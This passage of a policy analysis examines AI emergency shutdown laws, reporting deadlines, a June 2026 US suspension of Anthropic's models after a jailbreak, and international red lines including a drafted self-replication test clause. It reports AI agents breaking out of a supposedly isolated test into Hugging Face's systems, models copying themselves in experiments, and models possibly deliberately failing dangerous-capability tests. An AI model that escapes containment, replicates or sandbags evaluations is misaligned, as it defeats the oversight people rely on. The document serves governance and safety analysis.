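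Abuse would still be possible without an emergency power. Officials used export controls in June without any kill switch law, and they could do so again. A specific power with a judge and a time limit could protect companies better than no law, if it also stopped officials from using other statutes to the same end. Anthropic's draft contains such a restriction. The draft's weakness is that only the Commerce Department could bring a case, and it could choose not to, so a second route to the court is important.

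Opponents also argue that one country cannot switch off a model hosted elsewhere. This is true of open-weight models and of foreign developers with no business in the country, but much less true of the leading American companies. A US court can order an American company to stop its model everywhere, including on machines it rents abroad, and can punish the company if it refuses. California is unusually well placed for a state, since by its own count it is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies. An order that stopped only American models would still be useful after an accident with an American model.

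The objection that foreign rivals would keep working is stronger against long shutdowns. If American developers stopped for a year and Chinese ones continued, the most capable systems might end up with companies that American officials cannot control. A two-week shutdown would make little difference. Foreign competition is therefore a reason to keep orders short and seek agreements between governments, but it is a poor reason to leave a company's runaway agents connected to the internet over a weekend.

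## How much time a decision made in advance saves

A government that passes an emergency law in advance saves the time it would take to write one during the emergency. How much that helps depends on how long it still takes to notice the harm, tell the authorities, work out what happened and get the company to act.

### Where the time goes

The response time is the period between the start of a harm and the moment somebody stops it. It has up to six stages:

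| Stage | What has to happen | Effect of agreeing in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Lawmakers draft and pass a power to act | The stage disappears |
| Detection | Somebody notices what a model or its agents are doing | None |
| Reporting | Whoever noticed tells the declaring authority | Shorter, if there is a legal deadline |
| Finding | The authority decides that the trigger has been met | Shorter, if the definition is clear |
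| Order | Officials write the instruction and send it | Slightly shorter |
| Execution | The company carries it out | Shorter, if the company has rehearsed |

Legislation is usually the longest stage by far. The EU's AI Act took 39 months, and New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, 18 months before the law takes effect. Parts of a law may also need further rules before they can be used. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House bill, the homeland security secretary would have 90 days after enactment to write the rule requiring companies to report incidents and keep a way to shut down their models.

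Agreeing on a definition in advance lets officials make a finding faster, because they know what evidence to collect and don't have to argue about what would justify acting. A vague definition saves less time. For example, doubt over "structured testing" in the Kill Switch Act would have slowed a finding after the Hugging Face breach.

Deciding in advance does not speed up detection, since a trigger has no effect until somebody has seen the event. Lawmakers should also require companies to monitor their agents, but that duty has to apply every day, not only after something has gone wrong.

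Adding up the stages can overstate the delay. Officials can draft an order while the company is still investigating, and victims can defend themselves without one. Hugging Face removed the agents from its systems before it knew whose they were.

### The legal deadlines

| Law or proposal | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The company becomes aware of a covered incident | 15 days to report it |
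| | The secretary issues an order | 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, 60 days to go to court |
| | The company asks for reconsideration | 5 days for the secretary to answer, after which silence counts as refusal |
| California, in force | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| California's November report | As above | 48 hours to report it |
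| New York, from January 2027 | The developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred | 72 hours to report it |
| Anthropic-backed draft | An evaluator completes an assessment that finds an imminent risk | 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which must then persuade a judge |

National Law Review gives California's current limits, and CalMatters reports the proposed limit of 48 hours. The Frontier Act would reportedly also use 72 hours, so 15 days is starting to look outdated.

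Almost all of these deadlines apply to the company or its evaluator. The Kill Switch Act sets no deadline for the secretary's finding, which could take an afternoon or a month. Press accounts of the Anthropic-backed draft mention none for the department or the judge. A company that reported within 48 hours could still wait weeks for a decision while its model kept running.

The 72 hours in the Anthropic-backed draft are also less strict than they look. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), they begin only when the evaluator has finished its assessment, and assessments are periodic. If evaluators visited every six months and a dangerous ability were equally likely to appear at any time between visits, they would first see it three months late on average, and would still have to complete the assessment before the 72 hours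 began. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that critics think the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, but that would not change this timing.

The deadlines for a company's own incident reports all start when the company knows, or has reason to believe, that something happened. A developer that takes three months to notice an incident still has 15 days to report it under California's law. The California State Assembly analysis of the bill instead describes the limit as 15 days from the incident. That version would punish slow detection as well as slow reporting, but it could also put a careful company in breach before it had any way of knowing about the incident. Counting from when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed might be a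 fair compromise, although lawyers would dispute that date.

### Twenty-nine hours in June

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could shut down an AI model quickly without any agreed trigger. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

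Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June during a call with the White House about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

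Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called on Thursday evening and that at least five other companies also contacted officials. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side remembers a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. If Amazon called at around 5 p.m. on Thursday, the earliest reasonable reading of "evening", the process took about 29 hours, with less than five between the letter and the shutdown.

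The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic would need a licence before it let any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. His letter did not mention a shutdown, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off all of them. The restriction also covered its own foreign employees, some of whom it might have needed to fix the problem.

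Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's report on a copy of his letter, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the probable mechanism. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires.

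The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the order's breadth was new, because it covered every foreigner in every country.

Lawyers disagree about whether the letter was legal. Rozenshtein calls the framework plausible, but he doubts that using a model over the internet is an export, since the model never leaves Anthropic's servers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied anyway. A company facing criminal penalties is unlikely to challenge an order on a Friday night, so a legally doubtful power can work as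 quickly as a clearly legal one.

### A standard, a hearing and a way back

The official justification remained unclear. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, claimed that the jailbreak gave users a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. Anthropic answered that Amazon's researchers had only got Fable to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested eight other models, including much weaker ones, and that all of them could write the same exploit.

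Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the response was out of proportion. But the two sides might disagree even if they accepted the same facts. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests that a government could apply. It could ask whether a model gives an adversary anything that other models do not, in which case Anthropic's eight comparisons are a good defence. Or it could ask only whether the model has a dangerous ability, in which case the comparisons are irrelevant. The second test is easier to administer and would cover nearly every frontier model.

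A published standard would have forced the government to decide in advance which models to restrict. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a threat because they fell short of the level set by Mythos. Officials were therefore applying a threshold that developers could not look up. Hoefer notes that the government already had a centre for testing frontier models but no rule connecting the test results to restrictions. American and British officials had examined Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, but the model was offline within about a day of a company's complaint.

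Anthropic had no useful hearing. Its executives argued by telephone, working from a verbal account of the evidence. The Kill Switch Act would give a company that received an order at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday until the same time on Sunday to ask for reconsideration. If Anthropic had used all of that time, the answer would have been due by 19 June, a week after the order, but it would have come from the same secretary who issued the order.

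The Kill Switch Act would not have authorised the June order. A user who tricks a model into writing an exploit has not caused 10 deaths, and the model has neither interfered with a shutdown nor obviously pursued a goal of its own. The Anthropic-backed draft would have required a judge to accept that a catastrophe was imminent. An agreed trigger would therefore probably have slowed the government down. That delay would have been dangerous if Sacks was right about the weapon, but if Anthropic was right, it would have kept a useful product available, including to the people who use it to repair software. More than 80 security leaders took Anthropic's view and called the shutdown reckless, according to Krikorian's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

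Restoring access to the models took much longer than cutting it off. The letter applied "until further notice" and did not explain what Anthropic had to change. According to press accounts, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think no developer can build, and by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Ten days later the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reports. Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July.

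By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also rejected more harmless requests from programmers. According to DW, the company had also agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government. These conditions were reasonable. If Lutnick had named them in the letter, Anthropic's engineers could have started on them that Friday, and the restrictions might have lasted fewer than 18 days.

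Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, says the June order lacked a published threshold, a technical finding, a way to contest it and an independent review. The proposals in California's November report would supply some of this. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of loss of control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed. A developer could ask a court to suspend the order. These conditions would add little time before an order, because most of the extra work comes afterwards.

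Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale is based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Officials who used such a scale could reach a finding in hours. They would still have to decide which score justifies a shutdown, and it would be unwise to leave that to the companies whose products are being scored.

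### Twelve weeks without notice

In June the government heard about the problem within days of Fable's release. On 18 June, while both models were still offline, another AI incident involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned about it 84 days later, on 10 September. Even a perfectly drafted Australian shutdown law would have made no difference until then, because no official knew about the incident.

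Those two dates don't show how much of the delay was slow detection and how much was slow notice, and a reporting deadline affects only notice. The next table uses the legal limits to separate the two. For Hugging Face, it assumes that OpenAI became aware of its agents' role on 21 July, the day it announced that role. For Medicare, it counts back from 10 September to the earliest discovery date for which notice that day would have been on time.

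| Limit, counted from discovery | Hugging Face: last day to report | Medicare: earliest discovery for punctual notice |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 5 August | 26 August |
| 72 hours | 24 July | 7 September |
| 48 hours | 23 July | 8 September |

If the developer had known about the Medicare access from the start, a 15-day limit would have brought the news forward to 3 July and a 48-hour limit to 20 June. If it found out only in early September, neither limit would have helped much. In the Hugging Face case, even the 48-hour limit would have expired about a week after the company removed the agents.

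California's law might not have required a report about Medicare, since it covers few incidents in which nobody is hurt. Reports under that law go to the state's emergency services office, and under the Kill Switch Act they would go to the homeland security secretary. If an American company's agents entered a foreign government's systems, that government would depend on American officials to pass the information on. A duty to tell the owner of the affected computer directly would be simpler and would inform whoever can change the passwords.

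### Which harms leave time for an order

Suppose a harm does damage at a steady rate over a period *H* and the response takes time *R*. The response then prevents a share 1 − *R*/*H* of the damage, or none if *R* is longer than *H*. The table below assumes that a finding takes two days and that sending and carrying out an order takes one more. These figures are invented, but they are generous about the government's speed, except when compared with the June order.

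| Response | Total delay | Harm lasting 2 days | Harm lasting 30 days | Harm lasting a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a new law, taking 24 months | Over 2 years | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Order, with 3 days to detect and 15 to report | 21 days | 0% | 30% | 94% |
| Order, with 3 days to detect and 2 to report | 8 days | 0% | 73% | 98% |
| Order, with 80 days to detect and 2 to report | 85 days | 0% | 0% | 77% |
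| Automatic cut-off after an hour | 1 hour | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A legal trigger is most useful against harms that last between a few weeks and a couple of years, such as a fraud campaign or agents that quietly collect data from one company after another. Legislators are too slow for most of these, but an official who already has the power to act has time to use it. Faster reporting matters most for the shorter harms. For a harm that lasts a year, cutting the reporting limit from 15 days to two adds only four percentage points. It would be better to focus on detection, where taking three days instead of 80 adds 21 points.

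Damage often accelerates. If an attack spreads from computer to computer and the damage doubles every two days, reporting it 13 days sooner means 6.5 fewer doublings, so the damage is about 90 times smaller. Lawmakers worried about such attacks have a strong reason to insist on a reporting deadline of 48 hours or less. Other damage is complete at the start. Once a terrorist has copied a working recipe for a weapon, even an immediate order to stop the model comes too late to keep that recipe from them.

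The orders in the table would prevent none of the damage from a harm that lasts two days. A government could prevent about 40% of it if it acted as fast as the Commerce Department did in June and heard about the harm as soon as it began. It would also have to know which company to call, and Hugging Face did not know that when it disclosed its own breach.

This calculation measures time from when the harm begins. A trigger based on a dangerous ability, a near miss or a newly found weakness applies earlier, so it can work even against an attack that would be over in minutes. The June order had this kind of trigger, since officials acted on a jailbreak rather than an attack. The time available is then how long someone takes to exploit the weakness, which nobody knows in advance. A determined criminal may have found the same technique before the researchers did.

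Only measures that are already running can limit a harm that starts without warning and ends within hours. They include an isolated test network, limits on how fast agents can act, and software that disconnects an agent when it contacts an address outside its permitted list. Stock exchanges have used automatic measures for decades. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. The rule is set in advance and a computer detects the fall and halts trading, so no official has to determine that there is an emergency.

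Such a rule suits AI agents only where a machine can measure the condition and the response is easy to reverse. An unexpected network connection meets both requirements, but a suspicion that a model is deceiving its developer does not, and shutting down a popular model on that suspicion would interrupt hospitals over false alarms. A company could let software cut off a single agent within seconds and leave the decision to stop the whole service to people, as long as someone is on duty to make it. Anthropic has promised to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The Hugging Face breach began on a weekend, when many companies have fewer staff at work, so a law that requires a shutdown capability could reasonably also require someone on duty who is allowed to use it.

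## Red lines proposed between states

A government's shutdown order binds only the companies it can reach, so it would not stop a developer elsewhere from training an equally dangerous model. Several groups have therefore proposed rules that states would adopt together, which most of the groups call red lines. The proposals differ mainly in whom they would bind and in whether they would apply immediately or only when a threshold is near.

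### Five proposals

The best-known proposal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched in September 2025 to coincide with the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories want governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The text names no red lines. The organisers offer examples but leave the choice and the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This probably made signatures easier to collect, but signatories may want quite different bans, and governments have no specific ban to accept or reject.

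Chinese and Western scientists had already proposed five specific limits in a statement from their March 2024 meeting in Beijing, one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Under these limits, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval and help, seek undue power, substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do these things. The signatories, who included Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, signed as individuals, so the statement does not commit any government.

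Two months later, at an AI summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable unless reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Twenty organisations have signed, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article supporting the Global Call on an OECD website. At the summit, 27 countries and the EU also promised to identify thresholds. The Seoul promises are conditional commitments rather than red lines, because a company with adequate safeguards may go past the threshold. Each company also sets its own thresholds, so one could release a model that another would consider intolerable.

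Otto Barten, who runs the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, proposed a conditional AI safety treaty in 2024. The parties, which would have to include at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially dangerous training on their territory once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would use their tests to judge when AI had reached that point.

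By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would impose restrictions without waiting for a threshold to be crossed. This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation used to train AI, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. People could still use today's safe applications. MIRI proposes these measures because it expects a catastrophe if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods (*Summary*, 2026).

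| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it would forbid or require | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call | States | Lines still to be chosen | Once states have agreed |
| Beijing statement | Nobody, as it stands | Five behaviours and abilities | At once |
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | Safeguards, or no development or release | When a model reaches the company's threshold |
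| Barten's treaty | States | A halt to potentially dangerous training | When loss of control comes near |
| MIRI's draft | States | A cap on training and a ban on some research | At once |

The disagreement between Barten and MIRI goes back to at least 2023. That year, according to LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI), OpenAI suggested that binding international rules might become necessary once systems reached a certain capability, while The Elders, a group of former political leaders, wanted a treaty immediately.

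Barten's version burdens states less if the danger turns out to be remote, but it depends on detecting the danger early. Suppose states need six months to accept that the threshold is near and stop every large training run. If ability doubles every four months, the institutes would have to raise the alarm at about a third of the dangerous level, the same margin as in the earlier example of six-monthly tests. MIRI's version does not rely on tests of dangerous abilities, which a model might recognise and deliberately fail. But its burdens start immediately and fall on everyone, even if superintelligence is decades away. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would work technically if states adopted it today, but they concede that the political will does not exist and that better training methods could weaken the agreement.

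### Uses, behaviours and development

Some of these lines restrict people, some restrict how an AI system behaves, and others restrict what anyone may build. The kind of line largely determines who must obey it and how anyone could check compliance.

A ban on a use does not restrict the technology itself. For example, the police may be forbidden to use a model to analyse camera footage of a whole city, even if the model is able to do it. Other examples from the Global Call are giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and passing off an AI as a human being. The nuclear ban has made the most progress. President Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which was easy to agree to because neither government wanted to hand over that decision.

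A red line against mass surveillance is harder to agree on because some governments want to conduct it. The Global Call points out that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021 that opposes mass surveillance and social scoring. However, the recommendation is not binding.

Human rights groups often use the term "red lines" to mean only this kind of line. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) proposes bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and manipulative systems, and argues that these bans would merely apply existing human rights law to AI. None of them would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which involved no forbidden use by a person. The term therefore covers two campaigns with rather different concerns.

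A ban on a behaviour applies whatever the user wants, so a model that must never help to make a biological weapon has to refuse even when a user tries to trick it. The developer would have to prove in advance that the model will comply, as the operator of a nuclear plant must prove that a meltdown is extremely unlikely. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* admits that developers of many current language models "probably" cannot do this. If so, strictly enforcing the ban would also stop the development of these models until somebody found a better way to build them.

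The Global Call's line on shutdown also covers more than it first appears to. It would prohibit developing any system that people cannot immediately switch off once they lose meaningful control of it. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot switch off other people's copies, so a strict reading would ban capable open-weight models. Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models, signed the Call, so it presumably reads the line more narrowly, perhaps as a duty on whoever runs each copy to be able to switch it off.

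Limits on development are the easiest to check, because inspectors can count chips and computation without interpreting a model's reasoning. They are also the least selective, since a cap on training would block a model for designing medicines as well as one for designing weapons if both need the same computation. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) for forbidding only superintelligence itself. That would allow ordinary models, but states would have to define superintelligence before anyone had built it.

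### Turning a slogan into a clause

Self-replication is a good line to draft because copying is a definite act. "Power-seeking" is vaguer, since it could describe a model that requests a faster computer to finish its work. The organisers' article recommends describing what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then using cases to narrow the grey area between them. The starting text is the Global Call's example, which would ban systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

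The first phrase to cut is "significantly improving", because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models already do much of the work of developing their successors, and experts disagree about how much the models speed it up. A separate clause should cover improvement.

"Replicating" also needs a narrower definition. Agents routinely start more instances of the same model to divide up a job, which raises little concern. The rule should cover a copy that runs on a computer the model's developer does not control and that keeps running when the developer stops the original. It should apply even if the model has slightly altered the copy's weights, since otherwise a trivial change would be enough to evade it.

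A red line against unauthorised self-copying should specify whose permission counts, because a thief could authorise a stolen model to copy itself. That permission should come from whoever lawfully controls both the weights and the computer that receives them.

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which divides self-replication into getting hold of the weights, getting computing power, getting money and other resources, and surviving on the new machine. Testing each part separately is simpler, but the results can mislead. If a model succeeds at each of four steps 70% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all four only 24% of the time. A red line that restricted any model able to manage each step at least half the time could apply to one that completes the whole sequence only 6% of the time. Testing the whole sequence avoids this problem but needs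 a more elaborate set-up.

Whether a model has crossed a red line on self-replication depends partly on the test environment. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, and concluded that AI had crossed the red line. But the models could reach their own files and had a machine to run on, so they did not have to steal protected weights or find a new computer. A harder test would start the model with no money, accounts or passwords on a network with the defences of a commercial cloud service.

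The clause should still let the model read its own weights. If testers withheld them, a good result might reflect the developer's security rather than the model's limits, and that protection would disappear if somebody stole or published the weights. The test network must also be isolated in practice, since the Hugging Face breach began as a test on a network that was supposed to be isolated.

A clause on self-replication should specify what human help testers may give the model. They could tell it to copy itself, or give it unrelated work and watch whether it does so unasked. Unasked replication is what people fear, but a model might do it only once in a million tasks, too rarely for any affordable test to find. Telling the model to copy itself measures whether it can, and the clause can then include a safety margin for uncertainty about whether it would do so unasked. Testers should remove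 the model's trained refusals and supply ordinary software tools. After giving the instruction they should say nothing more, because a well-timed hint can turn a failure into a success.

A success rate that sounds low may still be too high, because an escaped model can keep trying. At 5% per attempt, it has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Showing that the rate is below a lower limit takes many more trials. The figures in the table hold if the model fails every trial and the trials are independent.

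| Rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed, all without a copy | Chance of a copy in 20 real attempts at that rate | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 88% | 97% |
| 5% | 59 | 64% | 94% |
| 1% | 299 | 18% | 74% |

Ten trials without a copy would rule out only rates above 26%. The strictest row would block a quarter of models with a true rate of just 0.1%. If a trial lasts three days, 299 trials take 18 days on 50 identical test networks, which a company that spends billions on training can afford. Only the first series should count, because a developer could otherwise repeat the series until no trial produced a copy.

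With the 1% row, the clause might read:

> No party shall allow anyone under its jurisdiction to deploy a covered model, or to connect it to an outside network, unless the model has failed to replicate in each of its first 299 trials. In each trial the testers shall remove the model's refusals, give it ordinary software tools and a readable copy of its weights, and instruct it to copy itself. They shall give it no money, accounts, passwords or further help. Each trial shall last 72 hours, on an isolated network with the defences of a commercial cloud service. The model has replicated if a copy of its weights, exact or altered, runs on a computer that the testers did not assign to it and keeps running for 24 hours after they stop the original.

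"Covered model" could mean any model above a compute threshold. A state might object to any of the numbers, but they would be definite.

The rewriting also turned the slogan's permanent ban into a capability threshold. The clause restricts a model when a test gives a certain result, and by default the developer may not release the model until it has passed.

That default could be the main obstacle to agreement. Forecasters cited by the Global Call put the median date for AI that can replicate and spread on the internet at 2027, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test in July 2026. Moving a frontier model's weights and finding enough chips to run them is still difficult, so those agents might have failed to copy themselves and therefore passed the clause's test. But if a model already on sale copied itself in the test, governments would have to withdraw a popular product or raise the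 permitted rate. As a compromise, they could require tighter security for any model that shows it can copy itself, and keep the absolute ban for actual unauthorised copying outside the laboratory.

### Where the talks stand in December 2026

The campaign published a calendar, and governments have fallen behind it at each step.

| What the campaign hoped for | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
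| February: states endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India | Global Partners Digital warned afterwards that AI governance was "drifting into a void" |
| The UN's scientific panel describes a consensus on clear, verifiable lines | The panel published a preliminary report on trends in AI and the weakness of safeguards |
| July: the UN Global Dialogue produces a document defining the lines | Governments found little common ground and will reconvene in May 2027 |
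| By the end of the year: a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement opens negotiations | No sign of either |

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Red lines were among its priorities, according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026). But EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, found that national statements did not share a vocabulary. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. The statements also contained very little about which forum should stop AI from becoming a threat to peace.

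The scientific panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, both signed the Global Call, so they are sympathetic to the idea of red lines. The panel can supply evidence, but it can't commit any government. It has warned that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act, according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

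The organisers find more agreement in their own workshops, where they say the same six risks came up each time: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. One of these events, which The Future Society describes in *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), drew over 140 people to London in December 2025. People who attend a workshop on unacceptable risks probably care about them already, and agreeing on a list of topics is far from agreeing on the wording of a clause.

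The United States and China have made more progress, though on narrower matters. In late September 2026 they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials have held a formal session of the dialogue.

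The Shenzhen meeting did produce something like a red line on the military use of AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Officers could count as "involved" by approving a long list of targets in a few seconds, and nobody has defined "major". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, so each government could later insist that it had agreed to its own version.

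Governments will almost certainly miss the campaign's goal of agreeing on red lines by the end of 2026. The campaign's published plan is less ambitious than that headline goal, because a resolution or ministerial statement that only opened negotiations would satisfy it. A small group of willing states could still issue one in the last weeks of the year. The leaders of the largest economies will meet in Miami in December for the G20 summit, but the host government opposes international red lines.

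### Governments that object

According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. He accepted that AI had some bad elements and needed careful handling, but he believes the United States leads the world in it and does not want to endanger that lead. The bilateral talks fit this view because a warning channel restricts no American company, while a red line on development would restrict American companies more than those of any other country.

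China's leaders speak more warmly of cooperation, and in July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI. Beijing gives up less by doing this than Washington would while American companies are ahead. The two countries also disagree over access to computing power, which any limit on development would have to cover. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected.

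Many developing countries have a different worry. Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact, recalls in an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that some of them asked whether talk of safety was a way to deny them the technology. They were thinking of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. She sees more agreement on safety now, but priorities still differ. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026) reports that in the UN's consultation before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups chose safety.

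The worry is reasonable for a cap on training, which would keep a few countries ahead. It applies much less to bans on particular uses or on self-replication, which would not stop a country from using AI in its hospitals. Supporters of red lines could pair them with guaranteed access to safe models. The legal scholars at EJIL: Talk! think access is the only theme on which the UN process could deliver commitments.

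A clear, widely supported red line can still fail to become a treaty, as autonomous weapons show. Diplomats have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014. Scores of countries support a treaty against them, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wants them banned. But the United States, Russia and Israel have resisted negotiating a binding ban, according to Common Dreams' *AI 'Must Be Governed,' Says UN Chief, Sounding Alarm Over Killer Robots* (2026).

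Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, called agreement among all 193 members "almost impossible" and urged groups of countries to go ahead without the rest. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr apply this approach to frontier AI in a commentary that PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. They want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, with the EU, to set red lines by the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 and to admit to their markets only models that have passed tests and independent audits. The threat of exclusion is credible because developers want those customers. But, like the EU's powers, it would not cover a model that a laboratory used only internally.

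In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, the Korean law professor Lee Jae-min (2026) proposes emergency channels, a still smaller step that Lee regards as perhaps the minimum rivals can accept. A hotline would not prohibit anything, but it could shorten the delay between one country discovering an incident and another responding.

### The international lawyers' case

*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that the AI industry's warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Hongju Koh, a former chief lawyer of the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton published it on 16 September, days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development.

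During the COVID-19 pandemic, while governments were deadlocked, Koh and other lawyers formed the Oxford Process, which issued statements on how existing law applies to cyberattacks on hospitals, elections and infrastructure. More than 100 specialists signed each one, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, and the group plans to turn to AI. Lawyers can write such a statement in months because no parliament has to ratify it. The reasoning behind this approach, set out in an earlier Just Security essay, is that most international rules are general enough to cover technologies that nobody foresaw.

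Existing law would help most after an incident like the Medicare one, when a company from one country has harmed another country's systems and the victim needs grounds for a complaint. It is much less useful for red lines on model behaviour, because no general rule on sovereignty or human rights specifies how often a model may copy itself in a test, and states would have to agree on that number.

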